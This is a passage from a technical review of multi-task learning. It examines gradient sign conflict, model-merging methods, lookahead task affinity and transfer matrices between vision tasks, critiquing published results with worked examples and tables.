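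After the first step, Adam uses gradient averages over recent batches, so a parameter moves nearly the full step size if its gradient keeps the same sign and barely moves if the sign keeps changing. Signs therefore matter only if they persist over many batches, and a count of sign agreements from a single batch may mostly reflect noise.

### Gradient Sign Dropout

Chen, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Just Pick a Sign*, turned sign conflict into a training method called Gradient Sign Dropout. For each position in the network where several losses send a gradient, they compute a "positive sign purity", which is the positive gradients' share of the total magnitude:

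$$P = \frac{G_{+}}{G_{+} + G_{-}}$$

Here G₊ is the sum of the positive gradients at that position, and G₋ is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. P is 1 if all the gradients are positive, 0 if all are negative, and 0.5 if G₊ and G₋ are equal. Unlike a count of signs, P accounts for magnitude at each position, so gradients of 7 and −3 give a purity of 0.7. At (0, 10) in the two-parameter example, the purity is 0.5 for x and 1 for y, but on the rotated axes it is 1 for both.

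At each training step, the method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each position. If the number is below P, it keeps only the positive gradients, and otherwise it keeps only the negative ones. With gradients of 7 and −3, it keeps the 7 with probability 0.7 and the −3 with probability 0.3. The average result is 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4, the same as the ordinary sum. The method therefore leaves the gradient unchanged on average but adds noise where the losses conflict.

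This noise prevents training from settling where opposed gradients cancel. Chen and colleagues proved that the update is certain to be zero only where every loss's gradient is zero. They argue that this helps the network leave poor compromises and find a point that is good for all the losses, but such a point may not exist. In the two-parameter example, the method never settles at the origin. With a step size of 0.1, x fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.16, and each loss averages about 0.51 instead of 0.50.

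In practice, the method usually acts on the activations (the intermediate outputs) of the last shared layer, because this is cheaper than computing every objective's gradient on all the shared parameters. Its purities are therefore not the same as sign agreement over the parameters. Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary joint training on three problems:

- **Faces.** A network predicted 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity photographs. The error fell from 8.71% to 8.52%, with a standard deviation of at most 0.02 points between runs.
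- **Everyday objects.** A network learned a 100-class dataset together with a much larger image dataset. Joint training had already reduced the error from 33.6% to 29.8%, and the method reduced it further to 29.1%.
- **Vehicles.** A detector located vehicles in three-dimensional laser scans. Its average precision, a standard detection score, rose from 57.1% to 58.8%. On a version of the score that penalises boxes facing the wrong way, it rose from 53.0% to 56.0%.

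These gains are modest and come only partly from measuring conflict. On the face dataset, a control that ignored purity and chose the sign by a fair coin flip had an error of 8.60%, so random noise accounts for more than half of the improvement. Purity mattered more for vehicles, where the control reduced the direction-sensitive score to 50.5%. For the everyday objects, the final version masked only the gradients of the 100-class task, and the paper credits this with reducing overfitting.

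To measure how consistent the signs were, Chen and colleagues also tracked the share of gradients that the method let through on the face dataset. This share did not improve during ordinary training but rose noticeably with the method. The network therefore reached a region with less sign conflict and made fewer errors, but this does not establish that sign conflict caused the errors. The experiments also did not test whether pairs of tasks with more sign conflict had worse transfer gains.

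### Sign conflicts when models merge

No published study appears to have tested whether sign agreement between gradients predicts final transfer gain. The closest evidence comes from model merging, in which researchers combine models fine-tuned from the same starting point by adding or averaging their parameter changes. A sign conflict occurs when two models have changed the same parameter in opposite directions. Each change is the sum of many training steps, so it reflects a whole run rather than the gradient at one point.

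TIES, a popular merging method from 2023, is based on the assumption that these conflicts hurt performance. It discards each model's smallest changes. For each parameter, it then chooses the sign with the larger total magnitude and averages only the changes with that sign. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the original TIES paper found a strong correlation between sign conflicts and lost performance.

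A more recent test found no significant correlation between sign disagreement and the performance lost in merging. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model separately on eight language tasks and merged all 28 pairs with five methods. For the share of parameters with opposite signs, p-values ranged from 0.38 to 0.88 across the methods. The cosine similarity between the models' changes did no better. However, the distance between the two models' internal representations of the same inputs was significantly related to the loss for four of the five methods.

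With only 28 pairs, those p-values imply observed correlations weaker than about 0.2, but a true correlation of 0.4 would not be surprising. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a relationship. A larger study, *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 28 measures on 190 pairs of image classifiers, but did not include sign agreement. The distance between the models' gradients, which depends on length as well as direction, was the most consistent predictor.

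Khan and colleagues examined sign conflict more directly in a small model that answers multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned specialists for different skills and measured how each one's parameters differed from those of a plain fine-tuned model. For pairs of specialists, these differences had the same sign on 66.5% of the parameters that both had changed, compared with the 65.0% expected from their cosines. This agreement was mostly an artefact of subtracting the same plain model each time. The same comparison between plain models that differed only in their random seed gave a cosine of 0.50, higher than the average of 0.45 between specialists.

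Khan and colleagues' merging results also suggest that resolving sign conflicts matters less than choosing the right scale. Averaging four specialists' changes kept 52% of the improvement in their skills, and TIES at its usual setting kept 64%. Adding the four changes at half strength, without resolving sign conflicts, kept 75%. They chose half strength after trying several settings on the test questions, so its score is somewhat inflated, but the best TIES setting was chosen the same way and kept 76%.

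Scale also complicates comparisons between training methods. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) used TIES to merge pairs of 8-billion-parameter language models. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning lost 19% of their performance on average, and models trained by reinforcement learning lost 7.1%. The paper attributes the smaller loss partly to weaker parameter conflict, which it measures by multiplying the two models' changes at each parameter and taking the overall size of the negative products. This measure grows with the length of both changes. The supervised changes were about 8 times as long as the reinforcement learning changes for mathematics and 11 times as long for coding, so the measure would be about 90 times as large for the supervised pair even if the pattern of signs were identical.

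Moving a supervised model towards its merging partner harmed it much more than a random move of the same length, so length doesn't fully explain the harm. But choosing signs made little difference. Task arithmetic, which adds the changes without resolving conflicts, lost 18% for supervised models and 8.3% for models trained by reinforcement learning, close to the figures for TIES. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that sign voting works poorly for models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. For each parameter, its alternative method keeps the change from whichever model is more sensitive there.

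Merging is also a poor substitute for testing joint training. When Khan and colleagues trained one model on all four specialists' data, it achieved 116% to 120% of the specialists' improvements, depending on the random seed, compared with 52% for the average of the separate models. The four skills helped one another when the model learned them together. A loss from merging can therefore come from combining separately trained parameters, without any negative transfer between the tasks.

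## Lookahead affinity between tasks

Gradient cosines and sign agreement compare two gradients, so a researcher still has to infer what a training step would do. A more direct approach is to take the step and measure the result. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method based on this idea, called Task Affinity Grouping. The method trains one network on all the tasks, scores how each task's steps affect the other tasks' losses, and uses the scores to divide the tasks among several networks.

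### Measuring affinity and choosing groups

The measurement takes place during an ordinary joint training run:

1. Compute task i's gradient on the current batch, and take a trial step against it in the shared parameters only.
2. Measure the loss of every other task j again on the same batch, with j's own output layers unchanged.
3. Record one minus the ratio of j's new loss to its old loss.
4. Undo the trial step, and repeat for the next task.
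5. Take the normal joint step and continue training.

The score in the third stage is the lookahead affinity of i onto j:

$$Z_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\theta - \eta g_i)}{L_j(\theta)}$$

A score of 0.1 means the trial step reduced task j's loss by 10%, and a negative score means it raised that loss. The blog post *Deciding Which Tasks Should Train Together in Multi-Task Neural Networks* (Fifty, 2021) traces the idea to meta-learning, where a network trains to do well after a future update rather than with its current parameters.

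The method averages each score over the whole run, which gives one number for each ordered pair of tasks. The order matters because the affinity of i onto j generally differs from that of j onto i. For a group of three or more, the method approximates the affinity onto a task by averaging the scores from its partners. If b and c train with a, the group's affinity onto a is

$$Z_{\{b,c\} \to a} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(Z_{b \to a} + Z_{c \to a}\right)$$

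This average is only a rough guide when groups differ in size. Joint training usually adds the tasks' gradients, so for small steps the partners' effects also add up. If b has an affinity of 0.10 onto a and c has 0.02, the average is 0.06, so adding c to the group appears to reduce the benefit to a. The combined effect of both steps would be nearer 0.12.

Finally, the user chooses how many networks to train, and a search finds the groups with the highest total affinity onto the tasks. Each task's final predictions come from one network, but the task may also be trained in another network to help the other tasks there.

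The search never puts a task in a group by itself if the affinity scores come from training batches. A task's step on a batch lowers its own loss on that batch far more than it would on new data, so its affinity onto itself isn't comparable with the other scores. Fifty and colleagues point this out and suggest using validation data if single-task groups should be an option. Scores from training batches can rank a task's possible partners, but they can't show when the task would do better alone than with any of them.

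### What the score adds to the cosine

For a small step, the affinity is approximately

$$Z_{i \to j} \approx \frac{\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_i^{\top} H_j\, g_i}{L_j}$$

Here H_j is the Hessian of j's loss, the matrix that describes its curvature. The first term in the numerator is the fall in loss predicted from the dot product, which equals the cosine times the lengths of both gradients. The second term corrects that prediction for curvature along the trial step. The affinity therefore depends on the gradients' size, the target's current loss and the curvature, none of which affects the cosine.

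The losses in the two-parameter example are quadratic, so this formula is exact there. With a step size of 0.1, the affinity of A onto B is as follows:

| Point | Cosine | First term only | Full affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 0.98 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | −0.2 | −0.21 |

The curvature term makes the affinity at (0, 1) negative, whereas the cosine there is 0. However, everywhere on the vertical axis, the affinity equals 0.2 times the cosine, minus 0.01, so it contains no more information than the cosine. The gradients are longer further from the targets, but the loss is also larger there, and dividing by it cancels the difference. The affinities at (0, 10) and (0, 0) are therefore similar in size, even though the trial step changes B's loss far more at (0, 10).

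Averaging affinity over training causes the same problem as averaging the cosine. Over the first 44 readings of joint training from (0, 10), the average affinity is about −0.007, but the last reading is about −0.2.

Away from the axis, the affinities become asymmetric. At (0.5, 0), close to A's target, loss A is 0.125 and loss B is 1.125. The dot product is −0.75 in both directions, but the affinity of A onto B is −0.07 and that of B onto A is −0.69. B's step increases A's loss by a much larger fraction than A's step increases B's, mainly because A's loss is already small. Curvature adds to the difference because B's gradient, and hence its trial step, is three times as long as A's.

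Fifty and colleagues divide by the loss to make tasks measured on different scales comparable. This corrects for the scale of the target task's loss, but not for the scale of the loss that produces the step. If we multiply loss B by 10, the affinity of A onto B stays the same, but B's gradient becomes ten times as long, which raises the affinity of B onto A at (0, 10) from 0.186 to 0.96. The change is real in that B would also have ten times the weight in joint training, but it reflects the choice of units or loss weights rather than how well the tasks fit together.

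A high minimum loss also distorts the score. If label noise added a constant 10 to loss B, the affinity at the origin would change from −0.21 to −0.01, even though the conflict would be equally strong.

Affinity has an advantage over the cosine when gradients are noisy. Noise lengthens the gradients. This pulls the cosine towards zero because it is divided by their lengths, whereas the first term of the affinity isn't. If the noise variance at (0, 10) is ten times the squared length of each true gradient, the measured cosine falls from 0.98 to about 0.09. The affinity of A onto B falls only to 0.086 on average, as long as the noise is independent of the data used to measure B's loss. This fall comes from the curvature term, because noise makes the trial step longer.

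### The convex guarantee

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to trust the score, but its own counterexample shows that task b can have a higher affinity onto task a than task c does and still lower a's loss less in a joint step with a. From a starting loss of 7, b's step reduces a's loss to 6.96 and c's step reduces it to 6.98, so b has the higher affinity. But one joint step for a and b reduces a's loss to 6.09, while one for a and c reduces it to 6.07.

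The paper therefore states conditions under which the ranking must be right. Loss a must be strongly convex and smooth, meaning that its curvature in every direction lies between two positive numbers, α and β. The learning rate must be at most 1/β, and the three gradients must have equal length. The last condition concerns the cosine between a and the less helpful partner, c:

$$\cos(g_a, g_c) \le \frac{\eta}{4}\cdot\frac{\alpha\beta}{\beta - \alpha} - 1$$

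The paper calls this a mild assumption because the right-hand side becomes large when the condition number β/α is close to 1, which describes a nearly round bowl. With the largest allowed learning rate, the right-hand side simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{4(\beta/\alpha - 1)} - 1$$

Every possible cosine qualifies only if the condition number is 1.125 or less. At a condition number of 10, the cosine must be below about −0.97, so the guarantee covers only a partner whose gradient almost directly opposes task a's. Smaller learning rates make the condition stricter. The appendix illustrates the guarantee with a partner whose cosine is about −0.98, which suggests that the assumption is restrictive.

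The proof in the appendix also contains an error. In its last rearrangement, a term equal to (ηβ/2)‖g_b‖² disappears. With the term restored, the argument requires

$$\cos(g_a, g_c) \le -1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \eta\beta)$$

A cosine cannot be below −1, so this is possible, and the corrected proof applies, only when the learning rate is exactly 1/β and the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

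A small example shows that the printed guarantee is false, not just unproved. Let a's loss be ½(x² + 10y²), which has α = 1 and β = 10, and let training start at (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of a is then (1, 10). Let b's gradient be (−1, 10) and c's be (1, −10). All three gradients have the same length, and the cosine between a's and c's is −0.98, so every printed condition holds.

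| Step taken for | New point | Loss of a (5.5 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| b alone | (1.1, 0) | 0.605 |
| c alone | (0.9, 2) | 20.405 |
| a and b | (1, −1) | 5.5 |
| a and c | (0.8, 1) | 5.32 |

Task b has an affinity of 0.89 onto a, and task c has an affinity of −2.71, but c is the better partner for a joint step. A step for a alone already reaches the bottom of the valley in the y direction, so adding b's step doubles the move and overshoots.

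With a sufficiently small learning rate, affinity ranks partner tasks correctly even without convexity. Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization*, prove that higher affinity then corresponds to a larger dot product between the partner's gradient and the target's, and that a larger dot product gives a lower target loss after the joint step. But the curvature term is then negligible, so affinity ranks the partners of a given target exactly as the dot product does. These results also cover only a single step, so experiments are needed to test what happens over a whole run.

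### Grouping experiments

Fifty and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets. The first was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, from which they took nine yes-or-no attributes as tasks. They compared task groups chosen by affinity with those chosen by gradient cosine and by the method of Standley and colleagues, which first trains a network on each pair of tasks. Every network had the same number of parameters. The table gives the sum of the nine error rates, in percentage points.

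| Networks | Affinity | Cosine | All pairs trained | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.66 | 49.86 | 49.73 | 49.37 |
| 3 | 49.52 | 50.63 | 49.73 | 48.92 |
| 4 | 49.49 | 49.51 | 49.73 | 48.57 |

One network trained on all nine tasks had a total error of 50.00, and nine single-task networks had 49.99. There was therefore almost no net negative transfer to remove, and the affinity groups reduced the total error by at most half a point, or about 0.06 points per task. Affinity grouping achieved 54% of the improvement from the best possible groups with two networks, 44% with three and 36% with four. These shares are probably a little too low, because the researchers identified the best groups by their test error, which favours lucky runs.

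Affinity grouping's advantage over cosine grouping comes mostly from the three-network result, where the cosine groups did worse than training all tasks together. With four networks, the two methods performed almost equally. The clearest benefit of affinity grouping was its speed, since it found its groups 22 times faster than the method that trains every pair of tasks.

The second dataset was Taskonomy, a large collection of indoor scenes. The five tasks were to label objects, estimate depth, predict which way surfaces face (their "normals"), detect edges and detect keypoints. Here joint training did much worse than single-task networks, with a total test loss of 0.594 against 0.535. Affinity grouping reduced the loss to 0.529 with two networks and 0.525 with three. The paper reports a 10.0% improvement over joint training, though the losses in its appendix imply 11% to 12%. The improvement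 over single-task networks was only 1.5%.

The affinity groups had 9.5% lower loss than random groups, so the choice of groups clearly mattered. But cosine grouping chose the same groups, so gradient size, loss scale and curvature made no difference to the decision on this dataset. The lookahead method's advantage was that it needed 140 fewer GPU hours.

The Taskonomy results also help to distinguish conflict between tasks from a lack of network capacity. Tripling the number of channels in each layer of the joint five-task network reduced its loss only from 0.594 to 0.587, but the improvement should have been much larger if the network had only lacked capacity. On CelebA, larger joint networks did worse than the original.

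With three networks, the method that trains every pair achieved a loss of 0.492, about 6% lower than affinity grouping. Most of the difference came from keypoints:

| Task | Alone | With edges | With normals | With keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoints | 0.0910 | 0.0933 | 0.0568 | – |
| Edges | 0.0337 | – | – | 0.0232 |
| Normals | 0.0975 | – | – | 0.1110 |

Grouping tasks by affinity paired keypoints with edges. The edge loss fell by 31% relative to training alone, but keypoints did slightly worse than alone. Keypoints would have benefited most from training with normals, which would have reduced their loss by 38%. Normals did 14% worse in that pairing, but their final predictions could come from another network. Each loss comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the 38% improvement is unlikely to be.

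### Choosing a single partner

In a more direct test on CelebA, the researchers used affinity to pick one partner for each of the nine attributes. They compared the accuracy with that from the best partner, the worst partner and a random one. The numbers below are improvements over a random partner.

| Attribute | Worst partner | Chosen partner | Best partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −3.03% | 2.60% | 2.60% |
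| a2 | −1.95% | 1.29% | 1.53% |
| a3 | −3.04% | 1.72% | 2.37% |
| a4 | −4.14% | 0.72% | 2.67% |
| a5 | −3.87% | 2.29% | 2.75% |
| a6 | −2.08% | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| a7 | −2.43% | 0.74% | 2.40% |
| a8 | −1.59% | −1.59% | 1.61% |
| a9 | −6.21% | 8.38% | 8.38% |

The paper reports a correlation of 0.93 between the improvements from the chosen and best partners. It measures whether attributes that could gain a lot from the best partner also gained a lot from the chosen one. The calculation doesn't use the affinity scores, so the result is not a correlation between affinity and transfer gain. It also depends heavily on a9, which had by far the largest improvement in both columns. Without a9, the correlation across the remaining eight attributes is about 0.63.

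The partners chosen using affinity improved accuracy by 1.79% on average, which is 61% of the 2.93% improvement from the best partners. Without a9, the share falls to 43%. Seven of the nine choices beat a random partner, and two were the best available. Guessing among eight candidates would find the best partner for at least two attributes about 31% of the time, so there is only weak evidence that affinity can identify the best partner, though there is stronger evidence that it tends to find a good one.

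Choosing by affinity gave a8 its worst partner. Fifty and colleagues explain that no task had an especially high or low affinity onto a8. After normalisation, a8's highest and lowest scores differed by only 0.04, while the next smallest difference for any task was 0.16. A user could therefore have seen in advance that the choice was close to arbitrary. But the size of this difference doesn't reliably indicate how good the choice will be. It was only 0.17 for a9, where the choice was perfect, and 0.43 for a7, where the chosen partner gave less than a third of the possible benefit.

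### Timing, data and training settings

Measuring affinity at every step takes a lot of compute, so Fifty and colleagues also tried measuring it less often. Measuring it every ten steps made the procedure about three times as fast, and the resulting groups improved accuracy over random groups by 5.13%, the same as when measuring at every step. Measuring it every hundred steps reduced the improvement to 2.06%.

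Measuring affinity during only part of training also worked less well than measuring it over the whole run. The improvement over random groups was 3.67% with scores from the first quarter of training, 4.31% with scores from a quarter in the middle and 4.02% with scores from the last quarter. In the first few steps, all tasks appeared to help one another about equally, perhaps because the network was learning general features of faces. Some pairs later changed places in the ranking, while others kept an unusually high affinity throughout.

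When validation data replaced the training batch, the new scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones, and the groups had practically identical errors. This suggests that using the same batch for the gradient and the loss measurement didn't distort the scores much. The paper also concludes that affinity implicitly measures generalisation between tasks. That is true of one step, but overfitting builds up over thousands of steps, and a single step that is then undone can't reveal it.

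Fifty and colleagues also tested whether the best groups depend on training settings. They trained all 511 combinations of the nine tasks under the normal settings, with half the batch size, and with twice the learning rate. They then used the best groups from each changed setting under the normal one. Groups from the smaller batch size were 0.25% to 1.87% less accurate than the best groups for the normal setting, depending on the number of networks. Groups from the higher learning rate were 1.22% to 3.21% less accurate.

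This experiment compared final results, not affinity scores, so it limits what any measure could achieve. Even a perfect ranking of partners at one learning rate could be wrong at another. Part of the loss may be due to chance, since repeating the search under the normal settings would also pick somewhat different winners. Affinity scores held up better when the set of tasks changed. In two examples, the affinities between a1 and a7 stayed similar when the other three tasks in the network were different.

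### Later versions of the score

Later methods try to make the measurement cheaper, or to bring it closer to the effect of joint training. Ayman and colleagues keep only the first term of the expansion:

$$Z_{i \to j} \approx \frac{\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j}{L_j}$$

This version needs the tasks' gradients and losses but no trial steps. On the nine CelebA tasks, it reduced the time for training and scoring from 6.88 hours to 2.51, and its scores tracked the measured gains from pairs of tasks somewhat better than the original scores did. However, it ignores curvature, so the score at (0, 1) in the two-parameter example returns to zero. When the optimizer uses momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, the method adds that movement to the trial step. If the earlier steps came from joint training, the sign of the score partly reflects the influence of other tasks.

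*Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (Li, Sharma and Zhang, 2024) uses a first-order approximation around one trained network to estimate how the model would perform after training on various random groups of tasks, without running that training. The affinity between two tasks is an average over those estimates. This comes closer to the final outcome of training than a single trial step does, but it relies on the approximation holding over a much larger change in the parameters.

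Another weakness of the original score is that it leaves out the target's own training. Wang, Pan and Yu (2024), in *Towards Principled Task Grouping for Multi-Task Learning*, compare a joint step for i and j with a step for j alone:

$$S_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\text{after a step for } i \text{ and } j)}{L_j(\text{after a step for } j)}$$

This is a one-step version of transfer gain, with the single-task step as its baseline. By definition, it ranks partners correctly for a joint step, so it doesn't need to assume convexity. In the earlier counterexample, it would favour c over b. In the two-parameter example, the score for A's effect on B is 0.205 at (0, 10), −0.012 at (0, 1) and −0.235 at the origin. The change therefore makes little difference there. For a large set of tasks, the method needs nearly twice as many loss evaluations but no more gradient computations.

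Wang and colleagues also prove that averaging the scores within a larger group of m partners gives a result within η(1 + m)L²/C of the true group score, where L is an upper limit on the length of the gradients and C is the smallest possible loss. But the true score can never be larger than ηmL²/C in absolute value. The bound would therefore hold even if the estimate were always zero, so it doesn't show that the average is accurate.

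A workshop paper from 2024 looked at how the various gradient measures relate to one another. Morello, Grégoire and Verboven, in *Exploring Task Affinities through NTK Alignment and Early Training Dynamics*, connect them through the Neural Tangent Kernel, a table of how strongly a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. With squared-error losses, the dot product of two tasks' gradients is

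$$g_i \cdot g_j = \sum_{x, x'} e_i(x)\, K_{ij}(x, x')\, e_j(x')$$

Here e_i(x) is the network's error for task i on example x, and K is the kernel. A step for one task helps another when the kernel links examples on which compatible changes would reduce both tasks' errors. Cosine similarity and first-order affinity both divide this sum, but by different quantities.

Morello and colleagues recommend measuring early in training and averaging over several runs, which gave robust estimates on synthetic data with both linear and non-linear relationships between tasks. On CelebA, however, scores from the first quarter of training produced worse groups than scores from the whole run. The two-parameter example shows one way early measurement can fail. The dot product of the gradients is x² + y² − 1, which is positive outside the unit circle. Every run that starts far from the targets will therefore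 show agreement at first, and averaging over more such runs won't reveal the conflict between the targets.

Jeong and Yoon instead keep measuring affinity throughout training. They object that the original score leaves out updates to each task's own output layers, that a long-run average hides changes in the relationships between tasks, and that trial steps take too much computation. Their method keeps all tasks in one network but divides them into groups, which take turns updating it on each batch. After each group's update, the method measures every task's loss again. The update is part of training, so it doesn't have to be undone. The method revises the groups as the scores change.

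For a task outside the group that has just taken a step, the resulting score is close to the original affinity. Inside the group, the tasks have moved the network together, and the method can't separate their effects. It treats two tasks as helping each other if both losses fell, and as conflicting if either rose. This rule can hide a conflict. At (0, 0.5) in the two-parameter example, A's step alone would raise B's loss, with an affinity of −0.13. But a joint step for both lowers both losses, because the vertical parts of their gradients still point the same way. The same is true all the way down the axis, so if A and B start in the same group, they are never classed as conflicting before they reach the origin.

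## Transfer matrices between pairs and groups of tasks

A transfer matrix records the measured effects of joint training, which gradient cosines, sign agreement and lookahead affinity predict from measurements taken during training. Researchers train the networks, measure each task's performance on held-out data, and enter the results in a table with a row for each partner task and a column for each task scored. For example, the entry in the depth row and the edges column is the transfer gain for edge detection when a network learns it together with depth estimation. This can differ from the entry in the edges row and the depth column, which is the gain for depth estimation.

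Researchers fill in such tables in at least three ways, which can give different values. The effect of A on B in the two-parameter example, starting from (0, 10), illustrates this.

| Procedure | B's final loss | Compared with | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on A and B | 0.5 | 0, after training on B alone | 0.5 worse |
| Sequential transfer: train on A, then on B | 0 | 0, after training on B alone | None |
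| Train on A, then test on B | 2 | 50.5, before any training | 48.5 better |

Only joint training reveals the conflict between the targets. The improvement in the last row is large because the starting point is far from both targets. From (0, 0), training on A raises B's loss from 0.5 to 2.

### Taskonomy's sequential matrix

Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018), in *Taskonomy*, built a sequential matrix for 26 vision tasks, ranging from edge detection to scene classification. They assembled 4 million images of indoor scenes in about 600 buildings, with a label for every task on every image, so differences between images could not explain the results. They then took three steps:

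1. Train a separate network for each task on 120,000 of the images. Each network has a large encoder, which turns the image into an internal representation, and a smaller decoder.
2. Freeze the encoder from one task (the source), and train a small two-layer network to produce another task's output from its representation. The main results used 16,000 further images for this.
3. For each target task, compare all the sources and convert the results to a common scale.

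Four of the tasks, including colorising images and solving jigsaws, served only as sources. That left 22 targets with 25 possible sources each, or 550 single-source transfers. Transfers that combined several sources brought the total to about 3,000 transfer networks and 47,886 GPU hours.

The third step is needed because the tasks' losses have different units. Zamir and colleagues assumed only that a lower loss means a better output, and compared sources image by image. If the encoder for surface normals gives better depth estimates than the edge encoder on 75% of test images, the ratio of wins is 3 to 1. If these were the only two sources, their scores would be 0.75 and 0.25. With more sources, the scores are the entries of the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, scaled to add up to 1.

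The scores only rank the sources for each target, so they can't show negative transfer. Even two useless sources could score 0.75 and 0.25. The researchers measured the benefit of transfer separately by counting how often a transfer network beat a network trained from scratch on the same images.

Tasks with similar scores as sources fell into recognisable groups, such as two-dimensional, three-dimensional and semantic tasks. For some pairs, transfer worked better in one direction than the other. Surface normals, for example, were a better source for depth than depth was for normals, although it's easy to calculate normals from a depth map. The structure hardly changed when the amount of transfer data varied 16-fold or the size of the networks varied fourfold.

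This stability may not hold in joint training. Training on the target never changes the frozen encoder, so the two tasks don't compete for shared parameters. The matrix measures whether the source's representation contains the information the target needs, in a form a small network can use.

### Five tasks in every combination

Standley and colleagues used the same collection of images to measure joint training. They trained a network on every subset of five tasks and repeated this in four settings.

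| Setting | Network parameters | Training images | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 4 million | 3.9 million | Segmentation, depth, normals, keypoints, edges |
| Large network | 16.5 million | 3.9 million | The same five |
| Little data | 16.5 million | 200,000 | The same five |
| Other tasks | 16.5 million | 3.9 million | Autoencoding, normals, occlusion edges, reshading, curvature |

Segmentation means labelling each pixel with the object it belongs to, and autoencoding means reproducing the input image from a compressed version. For the small network, the next table extends the earlier four-task comparison of baselines to other numbers of tasks. Positive numbers mean joint training did better.

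| Tasks per network | Against full-size single-task networks | Against single-task networks of equal total size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.56% | −1.15% |
| 3 | −7.23% | +4.23% |
| 4 | −10.69% | +4.86% |
| 5 | −19.00% | +0.34% |

With three or more tasks, the choice of baseline changed the sign of the result. The right-hand column doesn't isolate the effect of adding tasks, because each extra task also shrinks the single-task networks in the comparison.

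The pairwise matrices compare each two-task network with single-task networks of half the size. Each cell in the table below gives two percentages, the first for the small network and the second for the large one.

| Trained with | Segmentation | Depth | Normals | Keypoints | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | – | −5 / +3 | −11 / −3 | −4 / −5 | −35 / +28 |
| Depth | +4 / +2 | – | −4 / +1 | +3 / −4 | +4 / +26 |
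| Normals | +9 / +11 | +2 / +7 | – | +1 / +89 | +12 / +72 |
| Keypoints | +5 / +3 | +1 / 0 | 0 / −10 | – | −5 / +61 |
| Edges | +3 / 0 | −1 / −1 | −4 / −5 | +1 / −3 | – |

Surface normals helped nearly every other task but rarely benefited from being paired with one. Across the four settings, the partner improved in 15 of the 16 pairs that included normals, and in 13 of those 15, normals helped it more than any other partner did. Normals did worse in 12 of the 16 pairs. Standley and colleagues suggest that normals make a good partner because they are uniform across each flat surface and change at its edges, which may help a network learn the layout of a scene. Fifty and colleagues' networks showed the same asymmetry between keypoints and normals.

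A single number for each pair of tasks hides any asymmetry between them. In the small network, segmentation gained 8.50% from normals, while normals lost 11.29%. The average, −1.39%, looks like a mild conflict. The gradient cosine has the same limitation because it is symmetric.

As in affinity grouping, a network can be trained on one task solely to improve its performance on another. When Standley and colleagues allowed enough computation for five small networks, the best solution used each network to predict one task, but three of the networks were trained on three tasks each. Normals and keypoints each did best in a network that learned no other task.

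### Results that did not carry over

The joint matrix for the small network had no apparent relationship with Taskonomy's sequential scores. The correlation was −0.12 after averaging the two directions for each pair, and it was also slightly negative in the other three settings. Of the ten pairs, depth and normals had the highest sequential score, but training them together made them 0.54% worse on average. Normals and edges had the second-lowest sequential score and the best joint result, a gain of 3.95%.

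With only ten pairs, however, a true correlation of 0.5 could produce a measured value of −0.12. The study therefore shows that sequential scores are an unsafe substitute for joint training, but it doesn't establish that the two are unrelated.

The joint results did not carry over between networks either. The correlation between the pairwise matrices for the small and large networks was only 0.08. That figure depends heavily on one entry, in which training with segmentation made results on edges 35% worse in the small network and 28% better in the large one. Without this entry, the correlation calculated from the published percentages is just under 0.3, which is still weak. The effect had the same sign in both networks for 13 of the 20 entries.

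The paper concludes that tasks are much more likely to benefit from joint training in the larger network. The average gain rose from −1.15% to 13.54%, but the number of positive entries rose only from 11 to 12. Most of the increase in the average came from very large gains for edges, and for keypoints when trained with normals.

Cutting the training data by 95% changed the matrix less than using a different network did. The matrix from 200,000 images had a correlation of 0.56 with the one from the same network trained on all the images. However, the average gain from joint training fell from 13.54% to 2.6%, contrary to the common expectation that it helps most when data are scarce.

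Chance may explain some of these differences, since each entry comes from a single trained network. The large test set makes the measurement of each network precise, but it doesn't show how much the result would change if the training were repeated. A transfer matrix also records outcomes only for the setting in which the researchers measured it, so applying it to a different network or dataset is a prediction.

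### From pairs to groups

Pairwise results aren't enough to predict what happens when three or more tasks train together. Adding a third objective, C, to the two-parameter example shows why. Its loss has the same shape as the other two, so joint training with equal weights ends at the average of the three targets.

If C has the same target as B, (−1, 0), training A with either partner leaves A with a loss of 0.5. Training all three together ends at (−1/3, 0), where A's loss is 0.89. If C's target is instead (3, 0), on the other side of A's, it is still a distance of 2 from A's target, so training A with C still leaves A with a loss of 0.5. But the average of the three targets is now (1, 0), which is A's own target, so A's loss in the group is zero.

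A has the same pairwise results in both cases, but training all three tasks together nearly doubles the harm to A in one case and removes it in the other. Here, the result of training B and C as a pair would distinguish the two cases. In a real network, even the complete pairwise matrix might not be enough, because the third task can change which features the network learns.

The only certain method is to train a model on every group of tasks. For n tasks there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs but 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. A hundred tasks therefore form 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ subsets.

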